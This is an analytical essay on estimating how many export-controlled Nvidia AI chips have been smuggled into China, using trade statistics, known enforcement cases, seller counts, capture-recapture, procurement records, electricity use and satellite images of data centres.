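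A triple difference could also help here. If the origin rule explains the gap, similar gaps should exist for laptops, which the controls don't cover, and for servers before October 2022. If smuggling explains it, the gap should have opened for servers after the controls began, mainly in countries on the smuggling routes. Malaysia's data-centre boom would not distort the comparison, since a server that stays there adds nothing to Malaysia's exports or China's imports.

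### What the price of a server reveals

Customs services put AI servers and ordinary ones under the same product code. Nanos and colleagues try to separate them by unit value, the recorded value of a trade flow divided by the number of items. They get $350,000 to $450,000 per item for servers from Malaysia and Indonesia, and argue that only AI hardware costs that much.

The argument is stronger than it first appears, because ordinary servers are so cheap that they can lower the average price noticeably while adding almost nothing to the total value. Suppose AI servers cost $500,000 and ordinary ones $10,000. For the average to be $400,000, about 80% of the items must be AI servers, and these would account for 99.5% of the value. An item may also be a whole rack, since Nvidia sells some of its chips in racks of 72. One rack at $3 million and seven ordinary servers at $25,000 each also average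 about $400,000, and AI chips would still make up 94% of the value.

Two seizures in Malaysia give mixed support for the price. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes one from October, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that it contained 30 servers, or about $407,000 per server. However, the 72 servers in The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) were worth only S$232,000 each (roughly US$180,000), possibly because they contained older or fewer chips. An analyst who looked only for items worth $350,000 or more would have missed the second shipment.

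Unit values rose steeply in 2026, and Nanos and colleagues note that they passed the average for servers going to the United States. This could mean that AI servers make up a larger share of the Southeast Asian trade than of the American one. It could also reflect the smugglers' markup. In the Russian case, Chupilkin and colleagues found that unit values of exports from Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic to Russia rose by around 70%. That increase covers all goods and partly reflects a shift towards more expensive ones, but it shows how much the price of a rerouted item can rise.

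Legal servers can have high unit values too. At $33,000 each, the roughly 40,000 licensed H200s in Grunewald's estimate would be worth $1.3 billion, and they would look much like smuggled servers in the trade data.

### Converting $11 billion into chips

Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The figure appears to cover servers that reached China by way of Southeast Asia. With a price in the middle of their range, and eight B200-class chips in each server, the conversion is:

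$11 billion ÷ $400,000 per server = 27,500 servers

27,500 servers × 8 chips = 220,000 chips

220,000 chips × 2.5 H100e = 550,000 H100e

The table changes these assumptions one or two at a time.

| Assumption | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 per server, 2.5 H100e per chip | 220,000 | 550,000 |
| $350,000 per server | 251,000 | 629,000 |
| $450,000 per server | 196,000 | 489,000 |
| AI servers cost $500,000, and cheap ordinary servers lower the average | 175,000 | 438,000 |
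| $1.3 billion of the trade is licensed H200s | 194,000 | 484,000 |
| Older chips (1 H100e each) at $33,000 per chip | 333,000 | 333,000 |
| Older chips with a large markup, at $400,000 per server | 220,000 | 220,000 |

Errors in the price change the result by less than 15% in either direction across the range that Nanos and colleagues give. The chip model matters far more, and the product code doesn't identify it. Grunewald reports two large batches of Nvidia chips from earlier years, one of 136,000 chips worth $4.6 billion and one of about 240,000 worth $7.5 billion. That is $34,000 and $31,000 per chip, so eight would cost $250,000 to $270,000. A markup of 50–60% would bring the price of a server with these older chips to $400,000, and an analyst who mistook it for a B200 server would overstate its computing power by a factor of 2.5.

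Newer chips are the more likely explanation for most of the trade in 2026. The servers in the Taiwanese case contained B300s, and the jump in unit values fits a switch to a more expensive generation. But whether smuggling appears to be growing depends on which explanation is right. Compared with ChinaTalk's central estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025, 550,000 would be an increase of about three-quarters and 220,000 a fall of almost a third.

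The same conversion gives a rough check on the earlier estimates. Juniewicz's gap of $3.2 billion for 2024 and 2025 would buy about 97,000 older chips at $33,000 each, or 64,000 B200s, equal to 160,000 H100e. The Malaysian route would then account for between a fifth and a third of the 452,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. That share is plausible for one route among several, but the check is too rough to show whether ChinaTalk's total is right.

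SemiAnalysis also uses private data to estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The $11 billion covers only a single year and some of the routes, so it isn't enough to confirm that estimate.

### What customs records miss

Smugglers can keep a server out of the statistics by declaring it as something else. In Malaysia, shippers declared the servers seized in October as electric components and those seized in June as "computer components". If the smugglers had succeeded and used the same description in China, neither country would have recorded a server, so the server code would have shown no gap. The $11 billion may therefore be too low even for the routes it covers.

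Fisman and Wei's work suggests checking unit values for signs of such relabelling. Ordinary computer components cost far less than AI servers, so a sudden rise in the components' declared unit value on one route would be suspicious. If a careful smuggler also declared a low value, the analyst could still count the items but would see no unusual price. Chupilkin and colleagues found that relabelling was not important in the Russian trade as a whole, but many Russian buyers wanted bulky goods such as tractors and cars, which are harder to pass off as something else.

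Searching individual shipping records for the names of chips finds very little, because smugglers have no reason to name the chips on customs forms. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total, or about 20 chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that counted chips named in six months of records, says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The method can still expose particular companies.

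Other chips come from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source. If China recorded servers assembled there as American, they would not appear in the gap between China's and Taiwan's trade records. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors before a server leaves. According to a summary by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, American prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants set out dummy servers with false serial numbers in American warehouses while the real ones went to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia.

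A server that a smuggler carries into China undeclared leaves the same records as one that stays in Malaysia, as the last two rows of the earlier table show. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia, which could include such servers, rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to almost $1.9 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Much of this equipment went into real data centres, some of which serve Chinese companies. If smugglers diverted a tenth of the March 2025 exports, they took almost $190 million worth of equipment in that month alone.

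Finding the missing tenth would require a count of the chips in Malaysia's data centres. Nanos and colleagues attempt a similar count worldwide and find that manufacturers consistently ship more chips than data centres outside China report having installed. The shortfall could include chips in warehouses, as in Megaspeed's case, and chips in data centres that report late or not at all. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, said it had shipped the server to Malaysia before it turned up in Shanghai. If the smugglers never declared the server on the way into China, its trade records would match those of a server still running in Johor.

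## Estimating smuggled chips from the cases that came to light

Customs records can't reveal a server that crossed the border undeclared, but prosecutors and journalists sometimes uncover one. The main estimates of smuggling into China start from such discoveries and scale them up:

total smuggled = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggled chips that investigators or journalists have found. If they have found 100,000 chips and the detection rate is 25%, smugglers moved 400,000. Nobody can measure the rate directly, because it depends on how many chips remain undetected.

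### Scaling up the allegations

In April 2026, Epoch AI made two estimates of smuggled chips and combined them. One covers diversion, when chips leave legal supply channels. It starts from 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of this total: the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case (141,000 H100e) and the 50,000 chips that Nvidia at first could not find at Megaspeed (111,000 H100e).

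Courts have not yet ruled on many of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived. Prosecutors specified only $510 million worth that did, though they also said that most of the servers went to China. For Megaspeed, the assumed range runs from none of the missing chips to all of them. Epoch AI then takes off roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting. With the midpoint of each range, the calculation is:

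Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 56,000

Other ten cases: 30,000

(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 154,000 H100e

The last step is to divide by the detection rate. Epoch AI's central value is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10–80% (a note to the same article gives the upper end as 60%). The table shows the total in H100e for several detection rates.

| Detection rate | If every allegation is true | After the discounts |
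|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 620,000 |
| 33% | 850,000 | 470,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation varies all the inputs at once and gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The last column covers almost the same range by changing only the detection rate. Doubts about individual cases matter much less. For example, Nvidia later said that it had located nearly all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is right, removing the case would lower the 620,000 estimate to about 435,000.

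The uncertainty is also lopsided. Lowering the assumed detection rate from 25% to 10% adds about 900,000 H100e to the estimate, while raising it from 25% to 80% removes only about 430,000.

### Where the 25% comes from

Epoch AI based its detection rate on research into other hidden offences, citing rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The tax figure is a doubtful guide because tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they normally miss by auditing people at random, while nobody can draw a random sample of chip smugglers.

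The fraud figure comes from a natural experiment. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, studied the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditing firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies had to find a new auditor, and investors and journalists suddenly looked at them much harder. The economists compared how often older frauds came to light at these companies and at others:

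detection rate ≤ share of other companies caught ÷ share of Andersen's former clients caught

If 3% of Andersen's former clients were caught committing fraud, compared with 1% of other companies, then at most a third of frauds would normally come to light. This assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier accounting research supports. A third is an upper limit because the new auditors presumably missed some frauds too.

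The best estimate of the detection rate was 33%, with a 95% interval of 24–45%, but the rate depends on how fraud is defined. It was 29% for securities fraud that auditors exposed and 52% for misconduct that led to enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission. An earlier draft of the same paper (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) put the overall rate at one quarter. Using a detection rate of one third instead of one quarter would lower an estimate of total smuggling by about 25%.

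Chip smuggling is probably harder to detect than fraud at a listed company, which must publish accounts that auditors, short-sellers and lawyers search for mistakes. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, report that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also limit what American officials can investigate in China.

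On the other hand, the fraud studies count companies, while an estimate of smuggling needs the share of chips. Large operations are easier to notice. If one operation moves 100,000 chips and 20 others move 2,000 each, investigators who find the large one and two of the small ones have found 14% of the operations but 74% of the chips. Epoch AI adds that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deliveries, so it uses a higher detection rate than it would for drug smuggling.

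Cartels may be a closer comparison, since they also involve several companies hiding a continuing arrangement. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, found that authorities discover less than a fifth of European cartels. An earlier American study, which Ormosi reviews, put the chance of discovery at no more than 13–17% a year. A smuggling operation that faced the same risk throughout 2024 and 2025 would have a 24–31% chance of discovery, close to Epoch AI's central value. Many operations started later, however, so they had less time to be caught.

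A detection rate of 25% is a reasonable guess, but this research does not rule out 15% or 50%. The rate for a given period should rise over time, as investigators finish cases they have not yet made public. In the Supermicro case, for example, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before prosecutors announced charges. An estimate made in 2030 of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 should therefore use a higher detection rate than one made in 2026.

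### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI's other estimate starts from the market inside China, where smuggled chips are resold. It needs no detection rate for individual cases, though it does need an allowance for chips that bypass the market:

total smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

The method comes from Grunewald and Fist, who wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of very roughly 20,000 to 800,000. They based the number of sellers mainly on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, which had found more than 70 distributors advertising banned chips and made contact with 25 of them. Some sellers might be fake and others might not advertise, so Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number could be anywhere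 from half to double the reported count, and used a range of 38 to 150.

Sales per seller are much less certain. Press reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, but they also described single orders of 2,000 or more. Grunewald and Fist used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The middle of each range, measured in ratios, gives:

75 sellers × 1,560 chips ≈ 117,000 chips

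This estimate is probably too low, because a few large sellers raise the average well above the typical figure. If sales per seller follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve, the average is about 2,700 chips and the total about 200,000. The actual total is less likely to be close to 200,000 if sellers have good and bad years together, as Epoch AI assumes they partly do.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers on one of the sites gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for the others:

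57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

This measures the stock on offer at one time, while the 140,000 is a year's sales, so it supports the larger estimate less than it seems to. Several brokers may also advertise the same chips. Double counting can affect the main calculation too. If the average chip passes through two of the counted sellers before reaching a user, multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller gives twice the true number.

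Epoch AI kept the range for sellers in 2024 and widened it to 20–200 for 2025, when journalists published less about the market. It also allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold over $1 billion of banned chips in this period, and that one seller accounted for almost $400 million.

Finally, Epoch AI assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, with an interval of 57–96%, partly because every diversion case known so far involved middlemen. Harrington and Wei point out in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that discovered cartels may not be typical, and the same could be true of discovered smuggling. Journalists find smuggling by contacting sellers, so they would mostly find cases with middlemen even if many companies imported chips for themselves.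 If the true share were 50%, the estimate would rise by almost two-thirds.

The seller method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines this with the diversion estimate to get an overall median of 660,000. The two estimates agree, as they should, since every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and sold. But each interval spans a factor of about nine or ten, so the two would still overlap if their medians differed by a factor of two.

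### Three models and one set of reports

CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI appear to have independently reached similar estimates. The table gives them in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
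| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Both later models are partly based on the first. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025, while Epoch AI reused most of the CNAS seller calculation. All three estimates depend on the same few newspaper investigations. If the Journal's reporters had found 140 distributors instead of 70, all three would probably be higher.

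The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e each, although Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third were older, slower models. For 2025, Epoch AI counted more B200s than ChinaTalk did, which accounts for about a third of the gap between their estimates. The rest comes from Epoch AI's higher estimate of total chips, 280,000 against ChinaTalk's 216,000.

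Estimates like the CNAS model's also depend heavily on what the press happens to find. In October 2023, before the large investigations, Grunewald and Fist had put the median for 2024 at 12,500 chips if there were a concerted smuggling effort. Their later CNAS estimate was eleven times as high and included a scenario in which cloud companies divert part of very large orders. One to ten companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverting 40–99% of them, could divert between 4,000 and 990,000 chips in total. Grunewald and Fist gave this scenario only a 20% chance for 2024, so it raised the upper end of their interval more than the median. The size of the two cases that dominate Epoch AI's list suggests that large orders deserved more weight, at least by 2025.

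A single indictment changed ChinaTalk's estimate noticeably. Its simulation had given a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. After prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, ChinaTalk raised the lower limit on smuggling, and the median rose to 312,000. The increase of 72,000 is about half the size of the case itself. In Epoch AI's diversion calculation, the same case counts for much more, because the calculation multiplies it by four to allow for undetected smuggling:

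106,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 340,000 H100e

The better response depends on how many similar operations remain hidden. If smuggling consists of many operations like this one, finding one implies several others, and multiplying makes sense. If there are only two or three very large operations, prosecutors may have just found most of the trade, and the estimate should assume a higher detection rate.

In a newer allegation, two people say that the batch of about 240,000 chips Grunewald describes went to China. If these were H100s and none were already on Epoch AI's list, the alleged total would rise from 282,000 to 522,000 H100e. At a 25% detection rate, that would imply 2.1 million H100e smuggled in all, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute inside China at the end of 2025. It seems more likely that the detection rate is above 25%, that the new allegation overlaps with the Megaspeed case,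 or that it is exaggerated.

### Capture and recapture

Ecologists have a way to estimate the detection rate from the data. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second sample and see how many have marks. If n₁ is the number in the first sample, n₂ the number in the second and m the number in both, the total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose 100 fish are caught in a lake, marked and released, and a second catch of 80 fish includes ten with marks. The second catch contained a tenth of the marked fish, so it presumably contained a tenth of all the fish, which means the lake holds about 800.

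The same formula works for lists of smuggling cases. Epoch AI has 12 cases on its diversion list and about six distinct cases with stated quantities on its resale list, and five cases are on both:

12 × 6 ÷ 5 ≈ 14 cases

The two lists contain 13 different cases, so this estimate would mean that investigators had found about 90% of all smuggling operations. That share is implausibly high, because one newspaper alone found more than 70 sellers in the market.

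The formula fails because it requires independent lists, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Five cases are on both of Epoch AI's lists because the same news reports described how a broker got the chips and how the broker sold them, so nobody discovered these cases twice. Without them, one list would have seven cases, the other would have one, and no case would be on both, so the formula would divide by zero.

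Even the number of matches is uncertain. The $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times reported included many Supermicro servers and happened around the same time as some of the alleged Supermicro shipments, so some chips may appear in both entries.

Some smugglers are also easier to catch than others. If careless ones end up on every list and careful ones on none, the lists overlap heavily and the formula gives too low a total. Ormosi's estimate of the detection rate for cartels had the same problem. It was based on companies that the European Commission had caught more than once between 1985 and 2005, which provide no information about companies that are never caught, so the estimated rate of less than a fifth is an upper limit.

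### What procurement documents add

A better test would compare lists that different people compiled from different evidence. Chinese procurement notices could supply one. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, traced a network of 374 companies and institutions in more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. If a second, independent list named 100 companies in this trade and 20 were also among the 374, the total would be:

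374 × 100 ÷ 20 = 1,870

The typical error depends mainly on the number of matches and would be about 22%. C4ADS, which searched more than 100,000 procurement documents with The New York Times, could provide a second list, but both searches would tend to find the notices that name Nvidia chips openly. Shipping records or court files would provide a more independent second list. With any of these lists, the estimate would cover only buyers that publish tenders, which large private technology companies generally don't do.

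Adding up only the documented chips gives very small totals. In six months of government records, C4ADS found 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. It also found 50 export shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million, enough for about 400 chips at $33,000 each.

A larger review by Reuters, published in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), covered more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures. It identified projects worth over 23 billion yuan (more than US$3 billion) that were designed around banned Nvidia chips. At $50,000 per chip, the price in one reported order for 2,400 H100s, the full sum would buy at most 60,000 chips. But the sum also includes buildings and power systems. If half of it was for chips, the number would be 30,000, less than 5%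 of Epoch AI's median.

Many of these chips may not be in China. Some projects are only plans, and Reuters could not establish whether the thousands of chips intended for a site in Gansu had arrived. The projects are better evidence of demand than of smuggling, especially because some specify the H800, which was legal to import until October 2023. Reuters reports no link between the projects and Megaspeed. Little overlap between two lists would normally suggest a large hidden total, but these documents don't show how the chips reached their users, so a link could easily go unnoticed.

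The same article cites a more revealing figure. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia supplied 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia says that export controls effectively shut it out of the market. If Huawei kept shipping at its 2025 rate of about 812,000 a year, it shipped 406,000 in those six months. Even with no other suppliers, Nvidia's share would then be:

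406,000 × 34 ÷ 66 ≈ 209,000 chips

This is five times the roughly 40,000 H200s that had entered the country under licence by November. Smuggling could explain the difference, but IDC may also have counted weaker Nvidia chips that the controls allow, or old stock that distributors sold in 2026.

### Counting what is missing elsewhere

The worldwide count by Nanos and colleagues needs neither a detection rate nor press reports. In principle, their figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China is the result of this subtraction:

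smuggled chips = chips shipped − chips installed outside China − legal sales to China − chips in storage or transit

The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends on how much power each one needs, including its share of the server and the cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives up to 1.5 million chips, which implies one kilowatt each. The Supermicro case allows another conversion, since Grunewald writes that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts and Epoch AI counts them as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The other two rows use rough allowances for power.

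| Assumption | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at 1.4 kW each | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| H100s at 1 kW each | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| B200s at 2 kW each | 750,000 | 1.9 million |
| Same mix and power as the Supermicro servers, at 100 megawatts | 1.2 million | 2.1 million |

All four results are far above Epoch AI's median of 660,000, but that estimate stops at the end of 2025. Nanos and colleagues published their estimate in December 2026 and don't give its starting date. Adding the 550,000 H100e that their trade data imply for 2026 to Epoch AI's median gives about 1.2 million, just inside the range in the table. The two estimates are therefore compatible, especially if the smuggled chips were mostly H100s.

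One reason the residual could be too high is that it may still include legal sales, which are large. At an assumed 0.7 kilowatts each, China's 1.5 million H20s would need about a gigawatt. Nanos and colleagues describe the chips in their total as restricted, which suggests that they left out the H20s, but the H20 has needed a licence since April 2025, so "restricted" could include it.

Some chips may also appear to be missing because they haven't been installed yet. If Nvidia shipped one gigawatt of chips a month and data centres took six weeks to install them, about 1.5 gigawatts would appear to be missing at any time, even without smuggling. SemiAnalysis follows the supply chain closely and has presumably allowed for this, but much of its data is private, so outsiders can't check how.

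Like the estimate of Huawei's leftover memory, the residual is a small difference between two large numbers. If manufacturers had shipped 30 gigawatts of chips and the analysts had missed 3% of those installed outside China, the missed chips would account for about 0.9 gigawatts, more than half of the supposed smuggling.

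## Electricity, cooling and satellite images

A chip smuggled into China on a false customs form still needs electricity to run, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that the data centre has to remove. An estimator who knows how much power a site uses can therefore work out roughly how many chips it could hold.

### Hidden output in Ukraine

Economists have used electricity in a similar way to measure businesses that hide from the tax authorities. Kaufmann and Kaliberda (1996), in *Integrating the Unofficial Economy into the Dynamics of Post-Socialist Economies*, studied 16 countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where many firms kept part of their business off the books but still needed power for it. Electricity use and output tend to grow at about the same rate around the world, so the economists treated a change in electricity use as an equal change in total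 output:

unofficial output = total output implied by electricity use − official output

The estimate for Ukraine starts from a total output of 100 in 1989, of which 12 was assumed, from earlier research, to be unofficial. Electricity use fell by about 25% over the next five years, which put total output in 1994 at 74.7. Official output fell much further, from 88 to 38.8. That left 35.9 as unofficial output, three times the 1989 level and about 48% of the economy. Surveys of Ukrainian firms outside the state sector gave similar shares, between 47% and 59%.

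The calculation assumes that each unit of output needed as much electricity in 1994 as in 1989. Each unit may have needed more in 1994, because half-empty factories still use power for lighting and heating. The unofficial share would be 43% if each unit needed 10% more electricity, and 35% if it needed 25% more. Kaufmann and Kaliberda listed several such biases in both directions and assumed they roughly cancelled out.

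Hanousek and Palda (2004), in *Mission Implausible III*, argue that electricity use cannot be relied on to track economic output. Czech production of steel, which takes far more energy to make than most other goods of the same value, fell from 21 million tonnes in 1990 to six million in 1997. Meanwhile, Czech households replaced coal stoves with gas and electric heating, which raised electricity use without a matching rise in output. Estimates of the unofficial economy also varied with the type of electricity use measured. An estimate based on total use put the Czech unofficial economy at 6.7% of output in 1990, while one based on household use put it at 15.2%. *Electricity Intensity and Hidden Economy in Post-Socialist Countries*, which covers 18 economies, also found that shifts between industries explained changes in electricity use per unit of output better than hidden business did.

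Electricity use has also been used to check Chinese growth figures. According to a leaked diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because he considered GDP figures unreliable. The check has the same weakness as in Ukraine. If steel mills close while software companies grow, electricity use can stagnate even though output is rising.

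### From megawatts to chips

Chips are easier to handle than GDP because manufacturers publish how much power each model needs. The equation is:

number of chips = site power ÷ (PUE × power per chip × equipment overhead)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment, so it accounts mainly for cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. A separate equipment overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that AI chips need. Epoch AI takes a combined figure of 1.74 from the design of a recent Nvidia server.

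Suppose a site has 100 megawatts (MW) of power and a PUE of 1.4. Nvidia rates the H100 at 0.7 kilowatts (kW) and the fastest version of the B200 at about 1.2 kW:

H100: 100,000 kW ÷ (1.4 × 0.7 kW × 1.74) ≈ 58,600 chips, or 58,600 H100e

B200: 100,000 kW ÷ (1.4 × 1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 34,200 chips, or 85,500 H100e

The site would hold 42% fewer chips if it used B200s instead of H100s, but it would have 46% more computing power. The table adds two chips that are common in China. The power figure for Huawei's Ascend 910C comes from Epoch AI's estimates for one of Huawei's data centres.

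| Chip | Power per chip with equipment overhead | Chips on a 100 MW site | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.70 kW | 102,600 | 15,400 |
| Ascend 910C | 1.5 kW | 47,600 | 36,200 |
| H100 | 1.22 kW | 58,600 | 58,600 |
| B200 | 2.09 kW | 34,200 | 85,500 |

100 MW can therefore correspond to anything from 15,000 to 86,000 H100e. Errors in the other inputs matter much less. For example, using a PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4 raises every result by 17%.

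### China's total electricity use

Applying the equation to a whole country is harder, because most data centres also serve websites, banks and video services. Suppose China's data centres use 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, close to the International Energy Agency's estimate for 2024. That is an average of 11.4 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI reports that AI data centres typically draw an average of 60–80% of their capacity. At 70%, and with a PUE of 1.4, the computing equipment would have a capacity of about 11.6 GW. The table shows how many H100e this would support.

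| Share of capacity used for AI | If all AI chips are 910Cs | If all are H100s | If all are B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 million | 1.0 million | 1.4 million |
| 20% | 1.2 million | 1.9 million | 2.8 million |
| 40% | 2.4 million | 3.8 million | 5.6 million |

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China is consistent with several of these combinations, so the electricity total cannot be used to confirm or refute it. If the chips were all H100s, an error of five percentage points in the AI share would change the electricity-based estimate by almost 480,000 H100e, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

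Evidence on AI's share of data-centre electricity is poor. Hanso (2025) reports in *More than Meets the AI* that China had 633 large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres in 2023. The centres built for AI were less than a tenth of the total, but they could have used a much larger share of the electricity, because AI servers use far more power than ordinary ones. Their share could also have been smaller, because some of them stood partly idle. Large ordinary data centres may also contain AI servers.

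China could power far more AI chips than it has, so its electricity supply, unlike the supply of memory for Huawei's chips, does not set a useful upper limit on estimates of its AI compute. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's huge expansion of electricity generation could help it narrow the gap with the United States.

### Counting fans from above

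Estimating one site at a time avoids most of this problem if the analyst can tell an AI data centre from other buildings. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports, company announcements or planning documents, then searches satellite images of the area. Epoch's researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, found a large patch of newly cleared land there, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

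Analysts identify data centres in satellite images by looking for three features together: cooling equipment with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, which makes it harder to recognise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

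Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, which has to remove about as much heat as the computers produce. An Epoch AI researcher told 404 Media that this is useful because there is often little other information about a site's power (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

Manufacturers publish the cooling capacity of their products. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of them and used regression, a statistical method for fitting a line or curve to data, to relate capacity to features visible from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. The calculation then has two steps:

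computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = computing power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE, the ratio at full capacity, is usually slightly higher than the yearly average because hot days require more cooling.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit stated that the towers could handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

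To estimate a site's chips from its power, Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip model from when the site opened and which chips its owner was buying at the time, allowing about three months for installation. This works best for companies such as Google, which mostly use their own chips, and less well for a Chinese internet company that might have Huawei chips, H20s and smuggled B200s.

### How accurate the method is

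Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true figure would be between 71 and 140 MW four times in five. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch AI had used some of the same data to adjust the model. Specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it.

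If the errors at different sites were independent, the estimated total for ten sites of equal size would be within about 11% of the true total four times in five. However, a wrong estimate of cooling overhead would affect the figures for every site.

The worst published mistake came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Epoch AI first applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW. The researchers noticed the mistake because that figure was implausible for such a building. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. A mistake that only doubled the power estimate for an unfamiliar Chinese site might go unnoticed.

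The design of some data centres unintentionally hides evidence of their computing capacity from satellites. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as servers use more power.

Small sites are the largest gap. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30–79%, up from an estimated 15% in November 2025. The database mostly covers the United States, and many sites below 100 MW are missing. The coverage figure depends on Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide chip sales, so it can't serve as an independent check on that estimate. Coverage is probably much lower in China, so an analyst can't estimate China's total by dividing its visible compute by 0.46.

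### Is anyone using the building?

Ordinary satellite images show construction particularly well. In October 2024, the company Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that would be running by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, it said the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that builders had not finished the foundations less than three weeks earlier. The steelwork did not appear to be nearing completion until August, though Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". By then, Khazna had moved the completion date for the first phase to December 2026.

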